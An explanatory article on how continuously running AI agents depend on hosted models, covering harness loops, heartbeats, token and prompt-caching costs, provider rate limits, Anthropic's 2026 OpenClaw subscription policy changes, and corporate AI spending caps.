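# Continuously running AI agents and their dependence on metered cloud models

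## How a continuously running agent depends on a hosted model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, runs them through tools such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the results until a task ends. Some agents run around the clock, checking an inbox every half hour, watching a server for errors or working through a queue overnight, without anyone prompting each step. Even when the agent runs on a laptop, its language model usually runs in a data center operated by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the agent sends a request over the internet each time it needs the model to choose an action. The provider charges by usage and can limit, change or end the service.

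A small software team might keep an agent running on an office laptop to watch its project day and night. The agent would read each new bug report, label it, set duplicates aside and, if the bug looks manageable, draft a fix for a person to review in the morning. These tasks are ordinary, and Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* suggests similar ones, including a weeknight run that labels new reports and assigns them to people, and a run that responds to an error alert by drafting a fix.

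### One turn of the loop

Developers call the software around the model the harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and the harness does everything else. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals*, which documents a harness named Hermes, gives a representative list of its tasks: assembling the text for the model, picking the provider, making the call, running the tools, keeping the history, and retrying or switching models when a call fails.

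Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes in detail the exchange between the harness and the model. Bolin works at OpenAI on Codex, a coding agent whose harness can run on the user's computer while the model runs on a remote server. Suppose the team's agent works this way, and at 3 a.m. someone reports that the installation instructions in the project's README file are broken. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive in one call. For Codex, that includes general instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, at the end, the task. The harness then sends the context to the server in a web request, along with a credential.

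Software on the provider's side cuts the text into tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one, and the model generates new tokens in reply. The reply may contain a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is the command line and the argument is an instruction to print the README. The model can't open the file itself, so the harness runs the command on the office laptop. It then adds the tool call and its output to the end of the context and sends the whole context back, so the model's input now includes the README. The next reply might be a command to try the installation, and the one after that an edit to the faulty line. This continues until the model replies with a final message that contains no tool call, which ends the turn.

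Codex resends the entire history with each request. OpenAI lets developers refer to an earlier response instead, but Codex doesn't use this option, mainly so that every request stands alone and so that customers who don't let OpenAI keep their data can use the product. The growing history affects the bill, and when it gets too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version. Because each step is a new request, the provider can refuse step 40 of a half-finished job as easily as it could have refused step 1.

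A task may well take 40 steps. In the documentation for its agent software, Anthropic estimates two or three passes for a question about which files a folder holds, and dozens of tool calls for restructuring a module and updating its tests. Bolin says there can be hundreds. He uses "turn" to mean everything between a person's message and the final reply, while GitHub, the code-hosting service, uses it to mean a single model call and what follows from it. Model calls are therefore a safer unit to count than turns, especially since each call costs money and can fail.

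Other harnesses work similarly. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the stages as taking in a message, assembling the context, running the model, executing the tools, streaming the reply, and saving the record. Only the model stage has to leave the machine. A freeCodeCamp tutorial explains that this happens through an ordinary API call, a request from one program to another over a published interface.

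### What keeps the loop going

Timers, events or the agent's own previous step trigger a continuous agent's next model call, whereas a chat waits for someone to type. This arrangement can be described as "machine-paced", though that is not an established technical term. People who build such agents mostly talk about loops, which Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that he no longer prompts the model and instead writes loops that do it for him.

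The boundary is blurry because an agent that a timer starts still runs at human speed if it waits for a person to approve every risky command. By contrast, Anthropic's routines, which are saved jobs that run on the company's own servers, require no approvals during a run.

A timer is the simplest trigger, and developers often call a regular wake-up a heartbeat. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described a harness that started a turn every 30 minutes by default. The harness sent the model a standing instruction to read a small checklist file, follow it, and answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. It then discarded the code word, so the user saw nothing even though the model had processed a full turn. At that setting, a quiet project generates 48 turns a day. However, the harness skipped the call if the checklist was empty or none of its timed tasks was due.

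By November 2026 OpenClaw's developers had made the heartbeat part of a general scheduler. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes periodic checks as ordinary jobs, each with its own schedule, context and history. Hermes still uses a heartbeat, which Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes as a recurring prompt. The harness inserts it into an open conversation as a normal user message once the agent is idle and the interval, at least 60 seconds, has passed. If several intervals pass while the agent is busy, the harness sends only one message.

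Event triggers let an agent start without waiting. A web request from an outside service or an incoming email can start an OpenClaw run, and a proposed code change on GitHub can start one of Anthropic's routines. With an event trigger, the team's agent starts work on a report filed at 3:00 immediately, but people outside the team determine how often it runs. A popular project might receive hundreds of reports on the day of a bad release, and each would start a loop. Anthropic sets hourly caps on GitHub events for its routines and drops any events above them.

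An agent can also schedule itself. If a Claude Code user starts a repeating task without setting an interval, the model picks the next wake-up after each pass, between one minute and one hour ahead. Anthropic describes short waits while a software build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending. The model can also end the loop. If it neither sets a wake-up nor ends the loop, the harness schedules one more attempt about 20 minutes later, and the loop ends if that attempt also sets no next wake-up. These tasks expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can run. An agent can also keep working within a single job towards a goal the user sets. Each time the agent is about to stop, a second model checks the work against the goal and sends the agent back until it has met the goal or used up its allotted turns.

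The loop can also include sub-agents, which OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes as background runs that an existing run starts. Each has its own session, context and token usage, and returns its result to the requester. The post on loop engineering includes a sample instruction from Anthropic that is close to the team's case. Every hour, the agent checks a channel for bug reports and keeps going until it has dealt with all of them. For each fix, it has agents explore three solutions in parallel and a judge review the results. One bug can then occupy four agents besides the one that found it, each making its own calls to the model.

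### What runs on the laptop and what runs elsewhere

None of OpenClaw's triggers needs the model to fire. OpenClaw's central background program is called the Gateway, and according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, scheduled jobs run "inside the Gateway process, not inside the model". OpenClaw stores the schedules and run history in its own database, where they survive a restart. The project's files, the tools and the transcripts are normally on the same machine. If that machine lost its network connection, all of this would remain, but the agent couldn't reach the hosted model, which chooses its next action.

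When an OpenAI model reasons before it answers, Codex receives some of that reasoning in encrypted form, and OpenAI's server decrypts it on the next call. The condensed history that Codex uses for long conversations also contains an encrypted item. The team would therefore have the record of the job on its own disk but be unable to read parts of it, which would make the job harder to move to another provider.

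The harness has few options when the model stops responding. By default, OpenClaw abandons a request to a cloud model if nothing arrives for 120 seconds. It allows a self-hosted model 300 seconds, presumably because home hardware is slower to start answering. It can then try a second model, if the user has set one up. If the run still fails, OpenClaw counts the provider's failure as an error of the job, and after repeated errors it disables the job and notifies the owner. This is sensible for a broken job, but a long outage could leave the team's nightly bug sorting disabled after the service has come back.

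An agent's operator has some choice about where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers. An open-weight model is one that other people can run themselves by downloading its parameters, the numbers that training produced. A local model is an open-weight model running on hardware that the user controls. An open-weight model can also be hosted. If a team rents one from a cloud company, the company can cut the team off like any other customer, although the team may find the same weights for rent elsewhere.

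Many harnesses can work with either kind. Codex can send its requests to any address that accepts the same format, and OpenClaw's documentation covers Ollama, a program for running models on the user's own machine. Changing the model can be as easy as editing a line in a settings file, but it is harder to tell whether the replacement can do the work.

The harness can move as well. Anthropic's routines keep going when the user's laptop is closed, because the loop runs in Anthropic's cloud along with the model. A repeating task in Claude Code on the user's own computer stops when the computer does. The two kinds of dependence are separate:

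| Arrangement | If the user's computer is off | If the model's provider is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Harness on the user's computer, hosted model (the team's agent) | Stops | Stops at the next call |
| Harness and model both in the provider's cloud | Continues | Stops |
| Harness and model both on the user's computer | Stops | Continues, apart from tools that need the internet |

### Three conditions for the next call

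The team's agent can take its next step only if the account has money or quota left, the service responds, and the team has permission to use the model. All three conditions must hold for every call, and a job can involve dozens of calls.

A continuously running agent most routinely loses access to its hosted model because money or quota runs out. When a user of Anthropic's routines exhausts the subscription's allowance, the company rejects further runs until the allowance resets, unless the user's organization has agreed to pay for the extra use. The service may also fail to answer because the provider has an outage or too many customers at once. A failed office router looks much the same to the harness, the software that runs the agent. The agent also needs permission to use the model, and sends a credential with every request. A provider can cancel that credential, close the account or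 withdraw the model, and a government may be able to order it to do so.

A remedy for one of these problems usually doesn't fix the others. Adding money to the account won't end an outage, for example, and waiting won't reopen a closed account. A person using a chat window who runs into any of these problems sees an error message and does something else. The team's agent can run into one at 3 a.m., possibly after it has edited a file but before it has run the tests, and what happens next depends on what someone has already built into the harness.

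## What an agent loop consumes and what it costs

Providers charge for both input and output tokens. In a long agent job, nearly all the tokens are input, because the harness resends the whole history at every step. An agent might send the model a few million tokens to change one line of a README.

### How resent history adds up

Let C be the number of tokens in the first call and d the number that each step adds to the history. The first call sends C tokens, the second sends C + d, the third sends C + 2d, and the nth sends C + (n − 1)d. Adding up all n calls gives:

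total input = nC + dn(n − 1)/2

The nC term is the starting material, which the harness sends n times, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps. The rest is the history that builds up, and this part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose the first call sends 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. A 50-step job sends 1 million tokens of starting material and 2.45 million of accumulated history, for a total of 3.45 million. A 100-step job sends 2 million tokens of starting material and 9.9 million of history, for a total of 11.9 million. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the tokens sent by almost 3.5, and the last call of the longer job sends 218,000 tokens.

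In practice, steps vary a lot in size, and a large output adds the most tokens when it comes early. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* warns that a command's output stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. If step 10 of a 50-step job prints a 30,000-token log, the harness sends that log 40 more times, which adds 1.2 million tokens. Anthropic suggests using a script to search a 10,000-line log for errors and pass on only the matching lines, so the model receives hundreds of tokens instead of tens of thousands.

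### Shortening the history

When the harness replaces a long history with a summary, which developers call compaction, the next call's input shrinks to near its original size. Suppose the harness does this once in the 100-step job, after step 50, with a 5,000-token summary. The next 50 steps then start from 25,000 tokens instead of 120,000 and send 3.7 million in total. Including the extra call that reads the old history and writes the summary, the whole job needs about 7.3 million input tokens instead of 11.9 million. With a summary every 25 steps, it needs about 5 million. If the harness compacts at a fixed interval, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square.

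The summary may leave out something the agent needs later, such as the exact wording of an error. The agent then has to find it again or, worse, carries on without it.

Starting a new conversation for each task avoids this problem, as long as the tasks are unrelated. Anthropic points out that when a session has covered three unrelated problems, the user pays for all three with each new message. The team's agent sends 11.9 million tokens if it handles two bug reports of 50 steps each in one conversation, and 6.9 million if it handles them in separate conversations.

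Sub-agents can save tokens for the same reason. Suppose the main agent has a history of 100,000 tokens and needs 20 more steps to find the cause of an error. It would use 2.38 million input tokens to do this itself. A sub-agent that starts from 20,000 tokens would use 780,000 and return a short answer, which also keeps the main history small. The saving disappears if the sub-agents do work that nobody would otherwise have asked for. Anthropic estimates that teams of Claude Code agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when each teammate plans its work before starting, because each has its own context.

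### Prompt caching

Most of what the harness resends is identical to what it sent a moment earlier, and prompt caching lets providers avoid processing it again. Before a model writes anything, it turns the prompt into an internal working state. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, calls this step the expensive part of handling input. The provider saves that state for a short time. If the next request begins with the same text, the provider loads the saved state, charges a low rate for that part, and processes only what is new. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, every major provider of hosted models documented some form of prompt caching as of September 2026.

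Anthropic publishes the most detailed rules. By default its cache lasts five minutes, and each use restarts the five minutes at no extra charge. Developers can pay more for a cache that lasts an hour. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists these prices for Claude Opus 5.5, per million tokens: $4 for ordinary input, $5 for input written to the five-minute cache, $8 for input written to the one-hour cache, $0.20 for input read from either cache, and $20 for output. Reading from the cache therefore costs a twentieth of the ordinary input price on Opus 5.5. The fraction is a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, a more expensive model, and a tenth on many older models.

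At those prices, the input for the 50-step job would cost $13.80 without caching. With caching, the provider writes each token to the cache when it first appears and charges the low rate for each later read. The job then writes 118,000 tokens and reads about 3.33 million, for a total of $1.26. For the 100-step job, caching cuts the input cost from $47.60 to $3.43. Output costs extra in both cases.

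Caching lowers the price of resent tokens but not their number, so cost still grows faster than the number of steps. Cached reads make up about half of the input cost at 50 steps and about two thirds at 100.

The discount applies only if the beginning of the request exactly matches that of an earlier one. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that a change anywhere in the text forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. A harness that puts the current time at the top of its instructions would therefore lose the cache on every call, an easy mistake in an agent that runs on a schedule. A change in the list of tools can have the same effect. Each model also has its own cache, so when an agent switches to a fallback model halfway through a job, the provider charges full price for the whole history on the next call.

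Delays can also let the cache expire, because its five minutes run from the start of a request, not the end of the reply. If the model takes four minutes to answer, the next request has to start within about a minute. An agent that runs a slow test suite can easily miss that deadline. At the end of the 50-step job, when the context holds 118,000 tokens, reading it from a live cache costs about 2 cents, while writing it again after the cache has expired costs 59 cents. Martin recommends the one-hour cache for agents that wait on slow tools. Anthropic's *Pricing* calculates that the one-hour version pays for itself after two reads and the five-minute version after one.

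### A session that cost 55 cents

A small example shows how the charges combine. Hingel (2026), in *AI Coding Cost Analysis*, gives the token counts for a Claude Code session on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that cost $0.55, and credits them to Anthropic's documentation. Hingel's employer, Augment Code, sells coding agents, but the figures are easy to check against Anthropic's list prices:

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
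|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the cache | 940,000 | $0.30 | $0.2820 |
| Written to the cache | 50,000 | $3.75 | $0.1875 |
| Output | 5,300 | $15.00 | $0.0795 |
| Uncached input | 1,200 | $3.00 | $0.0036 |
| Total | 996,500 | | $0.5526 |

Without caching, the same session would have cost $3.05, about five and a half times as much. Output made up half a percent of the tokens but 14 percent of the cost.

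Sonnet 4.6 is no longer the newest model in its line. At Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices, these token counts would cost $0.27, but newer Claude models split text into smaller pieces. Anthropic estimates that the same text now produces about 30 percent more tokens, which would raise the cost to about $0.36. Cached reads have also become cheaper relative to everything else, so their share of the cost would fall from 51 percent on Sonnet 4.6 to 34 percent on Sonnet 5.5, where writing new material to the cache would be the largest item.

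In longer sessions, re-sent history takes a larger share. tokenscope's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* (2026) covers a session of about 1,270 model calls that cost about $1,278, or roughly a dollar per call. Cached reads made up 66 percent of the cost, cache writes 20 percent, and the code the model wrote 14 percent. A developer at a software company reports a similar pattern in Atomic Object's *What I Learned From My Claude Code Dashboard*. On one busy day, 105 million tokens were read from the cache and 3 million were written to it. That is 35 tokens read for each one written, compared with 28 in the hypothetical 50-step job and 54 in the 100-step job. Two cases can't establish an average, but the formula seems to give the right order of magnitude.

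The largest bill with a published breakdown comes from Bun, a software project that Anthropic owns. Hingel reports that Bun used about 64 Claude agents in parallel to translate 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. They read 72 billion tokens from the cache and 5.9 billion outside it, and wrote 690 million, for a total of about $165,000 at list prices. At the current prices of Fable 5.2, the same tokens would cost about $89,000, mostly because cached reads on that model now cost a fifth as much.

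### What a heartbeat costs when nothing happens

The team's agent also costs money on quiet days. Anthropic notes that a scheduled task in Claude Code sends the full context each time, even while the session is idle. If that context holds 50,000 tokens, a heartbeat every half hour sends it 48 times a day, for a total of 2.4 million tokens.

The cost depends mainly on whether the cache survives from one wake-up to the next. The five-minute cache never does at this interval, while the one-hour cache always does, and each wake-up renews it. At Anthropic's current prices, a day of heartbeats costs:

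| Model | No caching | Five-minute cache, expired each time | One-hour cache, still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $19.20 | $24.00 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9.60 | $12.00 | $0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4.80 | $6.00 | $0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.24 | $0.30 | $0.02 |

These figures leave out the model's short replies and the first write to the one-hour cache, which costs $0.40 on Opus 5.5. Over 30 days on that model, the heartbeat costs $360 with the five-minute cache and about $15 with the one-hour cache.

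The five-minute cache costs more than no cache here because the team pays extra to save a state that expires before anyone uses it. Claude Code uses the five-minute cache by default for customers who pay by the token. Subscribers get the one-hour cache in their main conversation while they stay within their plan's allowance. Once they exceed it and start paying for extra use, Claude Code switches them to the five-minute cache unless they have changed the setting. That switch can make an unattended heartbeat much more expensive.

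Waking the agent more often can cost less. A heartbeat every four minutes makes 360 calls a day, but each call arrives before the five-minute cache expires, so the reads on Opus 5.5 cost $3.60 a day instead of $12. The one-hour cache is still cheaper, and sending less text is usually simpler. OpenClaw's scheduler makes it possible to give the periodic check its own context. If that context is only 5,000 tokens, 48 wake-ups a day on Opus 5.5 cost $0.96 without caching. A team could also run the check on Haiku 5.5 and call a stronger model only when there is something to do.

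Gaps of more than an hour outlast even the longer cache. One Claude Code user, prosperinai, found that 96 to 99 percent of the context came from the cache after pauses of up to an hour, and 10 percent after longer ones. The blog post *Claude Code Prompt Caching* describes a feature that Anthropic added in October 2026. When a long conversation has been idle for about 54 minutes, Claude Code summarizes it before the cache expires. This makes the summary cheap to produce, and the next message no longer carries the full history.

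### What measured runs consumed

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in about 16,000 agent runs. They had eight models each attempt the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times. This benchmark consists of real problems from GitHub with their code and tests. The harness, an open platform for coding agents called OpenHands, kept the full history unchanged. The tasks are similar to what the team's agent does at night, but a harness that condenses its history should use fewer tokens.

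On average, an agent run consumed about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn question about code and 1,200 times as many as a longer chat about a coding problem. The paper's abstract gives a round figure of 1,000 for both. These ratios compare different kinds of task, so they don't show how many more tokens an agent would need to do the same work. They do suggest that experience with chatbots is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use.

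Input accounted for most of the tokens and most of the cost, even with caching. Bai and colleagues attribute input's large share to its "exponential growth", but resending the history makes input grow quadratically, as in the formula, which is slower. They also divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into phases, such as exploring the code, fixing it and testing the fix. Cached reads were the largest cost in every phase, although Anthropic's list price for an output token is 50 times its price for a cached one. In one run that they followed step by step, the cost of rereading the history rose steadily, and the sudden jumps in cost came from steps that added new material, such as opening a file or running the tests.

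When a model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The widely repeated 30-fold difference between runs of the same task is the extreme. Harder tasks varied more from run to run. A team budgeting for one job can reasonably plan for the twofold spread, but an agent that works through thousands of jobs will probably encounter something closer to the extreme eventually.

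How hard a task looks doesn't help much in predicting how many tokens it will use. Professional developers had estimated how long each of the 500 tasks would take a person. About 7 percent of the tasks they put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they put at over an hour, and about 11 percent of the tasks over an hour used fewer than the average task under 15 minutes. The models' own forecasts were also poor.

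Using more tokens didn't reliably produce better results. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each model on each task by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, which suggests that much of the extra spending went to redundant work. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the comparison is between runs of the same model on the same task. But the pattern doesn't prove that stopping expensive runs early would save money without losing solutions, since an early mistake may cause a run both to cost more and to fail.

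The agents were also slow to give up. The eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi K2. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to detect problems they can't solve. One impossible bug report could therefore cost the team more overnight than several ordinary ones.

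### What has changed with newer models

Newer models have superseded all eight that Bai and colleagues tested. Anthropic no longer lists a price for Claude Sonnet 3.7, has retired Sonnet 4 from its own service and has marked Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder also have successors. The study's comparisons between models are therefore out of date, including the finding that Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. However, the growth of re-sent input comes from the harness, so a better model avoids it only by finishing in fewer steps or reading less.

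Later measurements from Anthropic show how much settings can lower the cost. In September 2026 Martin reported tests in which Claude Code looked for ways to cut the cost of applications that use Opus 5.5. On a simulated customer service benchmark, it found that about 93 percent of the prompt could come from the cache, which cut the cost by about 73 percent with no change in the success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, caching was already in place, so the savings of about 24 percent came from shorter answers and a lower "effort" setting, which controls how much the model deliberates and checks. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models can be cheap, but the smaller saving on coding tasks is plausible because coding agents usually use caching from the start.

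Martin's figures also complicate the finding that using more tokens doesn't improve results. On the 50 hardest tasks of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5 percent at low effort, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9 percent at maximum effort, for $19.00 per task. Each solved problem cost about $47 at low effort and $61 at maximum effort. The two results are compatible because Bai and colleagues compared runs that happened to be longer, while Martin compared runs in which the developer had told the model to work harder. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the last step up to maximum effort raised the cost of Claude Fable 5.1 by 46 percent and its score by about half a point, which is within the normal variation between runs.

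Bills haven't fallen with the price per token. Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million input tokens, and Sonnet 5.5 costs $2. When Sonnet 4 was the usual model, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day. Anthropic now puts it at about $13 per active day across its business customers, with 90 percent of users below $30. Developers may be choosing more expensive models, running more agents or giving them longer jobs, but the averages don't separate these causes.

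## Flat fees, metered billing and company spending limits

AI providers sell access to the same models in two ways. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee for an allowance of use, while a customer with an API key, a credential that lets programs call the model directly, pays for every token. A flat fee works for people because they stop to read answers, go to meetings and sleep. Someone who uses the model only at work, 40 hours a week, leaves it unused for most of the week, while an agent running in a loop can call it for all 168 hours.

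Suppose a provider has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month and typically cost $10 to serve. It takes in $20,000 a month and spends $10,000. If 50 of those subscribers start running agents around the clock, and each agent costs $400 a month to serve, total costs rise to $29,500 and the provider loses $9,500 a month. Twenty-six such users would be enough to eliminate the original profit. The $400 is hypothetical, but it is close to a real list price. A half-hourly heartbeat on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $360 a month if the cache expires between wake-ups, although serving it presumably costs Anthropic less.

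The provider would break even by charging everyone $29.50, but customers whose use costs it $10 would then have a good reason to leave. If 450 of them did, the break-even price for the remaining 550 would be about $45. Economists call this adverse selection. A provider that wants to keep a cheap flat plan therefore has to limit heavy users or charge them separately. Anthropic says in *Legal and compliance* that the limits it advertises for individual plans assume "ordinary, individual usage".

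### How rate limits slow or stop a loop

A rate limit caps requests or tokens within a period, which is often a minute for customers with API keys. An agent can reach the token limit long before the request limit. Suppose a provider allows 1,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute, and counts cached tokens. Near the end of the 50-step job in the previous section, each call sends about 118,000 tokens, so the provider would refuse the fifth call in a minute, even though the request limit allows 1,000. Sub-agents that share the account would use up the token limit sooner. When a call is refused, the harness receives an error, and a well-built one waits before it tries again, so the job takes longer but usually finishes.

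Subscription limits cover longer periods. Anthropic describes its Max plan as offering five times the Pro plan's usage "every five hours and every week", so a subscriber can reach either limit. A person who uses up a five-hour allowance may lose part of an afternoon. An agent that uses it up in two hours sits idle for three, then starts again. If the weekly allowance were worth ten full five-hour allowances, an agent working at this rate from midnight on Monday would exhaust it by 11 p.m. on Tuesday, leaving itself and anyone sharing the account with no usage until the following week.

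Anthropic added the weekly limit in August 2025 because some subscribers were running Claude Code continuously in the background, according to Bongshomoy's *অ্যানথ্রোপিক হ'ল রেট সীমাবদ্ধ ক্লড কোড*, a Bengali news report. The company expected the limit to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers, who could buy more usage at API rates. In the example above, 5 percent was enough to turn a profit into a loss.

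SpaceX has had the same trouble with Grok Bot, which it launched in August 2026 as a set of "AI teammates", each with its own cloud computer. By November, some users were using up their weekly allowances days early. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's reply to them that the cost of serving Grok Bot was "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

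### The OpenClaw change of April 2026

Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that late on Friday, April 3, 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced on X that Claude subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw and similar harnesses. Anthropic's email to customers, which a user posted in Hacker News' *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, set the cutoff at noon Pacific time on April 4, giving people who had built their agents around a flat fee about a day to find another arrangement.

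Subscribers could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they turned on "extra usage", a metered add-on, or supplied an API key. In the email, Anthropic offered a one-time credit ($200 for the Team customer who posted the email) and discounts of up to 30 percent on extra usage bought in advance. Anthropic also gave full refunds on request, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

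Anthropic gave capacity as its reason. The email said that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems", and Cherny wrote that the company was giving priority to customers who used its own products and its API. The subscription still covered Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's own agent products.

How much strain an agent caused is uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts a full day of one autonomous OpenClaw agent at $1,000 to $5,000 in API charges. This is an outside estimate with no stated method, and it fits poorly with the article's report that some users faced costs 10 to 50 times higher than before. Even a fiftyfold increase on a $200 monthly plan comes to about $330 a day. At the Opus 5.5 prices in the previous section, $1,000 would pay for the input of roughly 790 fifty-step jobs with caching, or 72 without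 it. A busy agent with poor caching could plausibly reach the estimate, but an agent that mostly checks an inbox would cost far less.

Critics thought Anthropic was favoring its own tools. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, accused the company of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open-source competitors. He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and, by their account, delayed it by only a week. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, which gave both sides a commercial interest in the dispute.

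A Hacker News commenter raised what may be a better objection, that agents built on Anthropic's own development kit, such as NanoClaw, should be exempt because the same rate limits could apply to them as to Claude Code. OpenClaw's users could ask for the same exemption. A possible answer is that Anthropic sets those limits expecting that most people won't reach them. An always-on agent that uses its whole allowance in every window costs Anthropic far more than an average subscriber does, without breaking any limit. A harness that caches badly also makes the provider do more processing for the same work. Cherny contributed changes that improved OpenClaw's caching, which suggests that Anthropic saw this as a real problem, and Steinberger credited Cherny with reducing the impact.

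The capacity argument doesn't fully explain why Claude Code is exempt, since it can also run on timers and work for hours. Anthropic has more control over its own harness than over other companies' and can, for example, make repeating tasks expire. It also benefits when developers stay with its products. The public evidence fits both motives, and Anthropic may well have had both.

Anthropic has since changed the policy. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the company announced separate "Agent SDK" credits, which paid subscribers could spend on programmatic use, including OpenClaw. The Agent SDK is Anthropic's kit for building agents on the software behind Claude Code. On June 15 the company paused its planned changes. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that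 use through the Agent SDK and third-party apps would for now "still draw from your subscription limits". In October Anthropic added API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans. It lists the credits at $100 a month for Max and $200 for Ultra.

OpenClaw users are better off than they were in April, but their position isn't secure. Anthropic's terms still forbid outside developers from using individual plan credentials to route requests on behalf of their users. This rule is hard to reconcile with the June statement about third-party apps, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce it without notice.

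### Metered billing for businesses

Businesses have mostly moved to paying by use. Metered use brought in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites the company's securities filing. Subscriptions are becoming partly metered as well. Anthropic's paid individual plans combine a fixed fee with usage credits, so customers can pay to continue after exceeding their allowance. Its business plans offer spending caps for the organization and, in some cases, for individual users.

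Metering solves the provider's problem because a customer whose loop uses 40 times as much pays roughly 40 times as much, but it shifts the risk to the customer. A faulty agent on a flat fee stops when its allowance runs out, whereas on a metered plan without a cap it keeps running up charges.

The change has also reached ordinary business software that includes AI features. *Business spend signals*, from the corporate card and spend-tracking company Ramp, found that products billed by use made up 36 percent of spending on such features, up from 24 percent a year earlier. Only 3 percent of the traditional software vendors that charge for AI features bill purely by use, but the median business that paid by use spent 10.6 times as much a year as the median business that paid only per employee. The comparison can't show how much of that gap comes from the billing method, since heavy users may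 be more likely to choose or be moved to metered plans.

An employee of the travel company Priceline said that a routine contract renewal for the coding tool Cursor was four to five times more expensive (Bellan, 2026, *The token bill comes due*).

### Bills and caps inside companies

The best-known case is Uber, which said in April 2026 that it had spent its annual AI budget in four months, as Mint reported. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times cites an Uber executive who said the budget for "agentic" use ran out in March, so the overrun may have involved only part of Uber's AI spending. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said it was hard to link the rising spending on Claude to more useful features for customers. Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool.

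A much larger reported bill is harder to confirm. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* traces the story to an AI consultant who told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. Neither that piece nor Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* names the client. The sum would be almost a quarter of Anthropic's average monthly revenue from metered use in the first half of 2026. At $1.15 per million tokens, the highest average price Ramp recorded that year, it would buy about 435 trillion tokens. Meta's employees used just over 60 trillion in 30 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting our conversations*, even while they were competing for places on an internal leaderboard. An expensive model could explain some of the difference, but the story rests on one person's account.

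Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* reports that in October 2026 Apple cut the daily cap on AI spending for some engineers from $300 to $200, and was planning to go as low as $100 for some teams. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 cap, which Apple considered lowering to $25 for some. These figures come from unnamed people with knowledge of the change. Employees can ask senior managers for an exemption. Gurman also reports a $200 weekly limit at Tesla. The media agency PMG allows its staff $50 a day, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*.

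The caps are easier to compare over a month of 21 working days:

| Company | Cap per employee | Over 21 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | $1,500 for each tool |
| PMG | $50 a day | $1,050 |
| Tesla | $200 a week | $840 |

Most developers would rarely reach these limits, since Claude Code costs an average of about $13 per active day, according to Anthropic. Apple employees told Gurman that few of their colleagues had used the full $300. The caps mainly constrain the heaviest users, who are probably also the most likely to leave agents running.

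For someone running a continuous agent, whether a spending cap is daily or monthly matters as much as its amount. A daily cap of $200 limits what a runaway loop can spend in a day, but the agent could still spend $6,000 in a 30-day month. With a monthly cap of $1,500, a runaway loop could spend the full amount on the first night and leave the agent's owner without the tool for the rest of the month.

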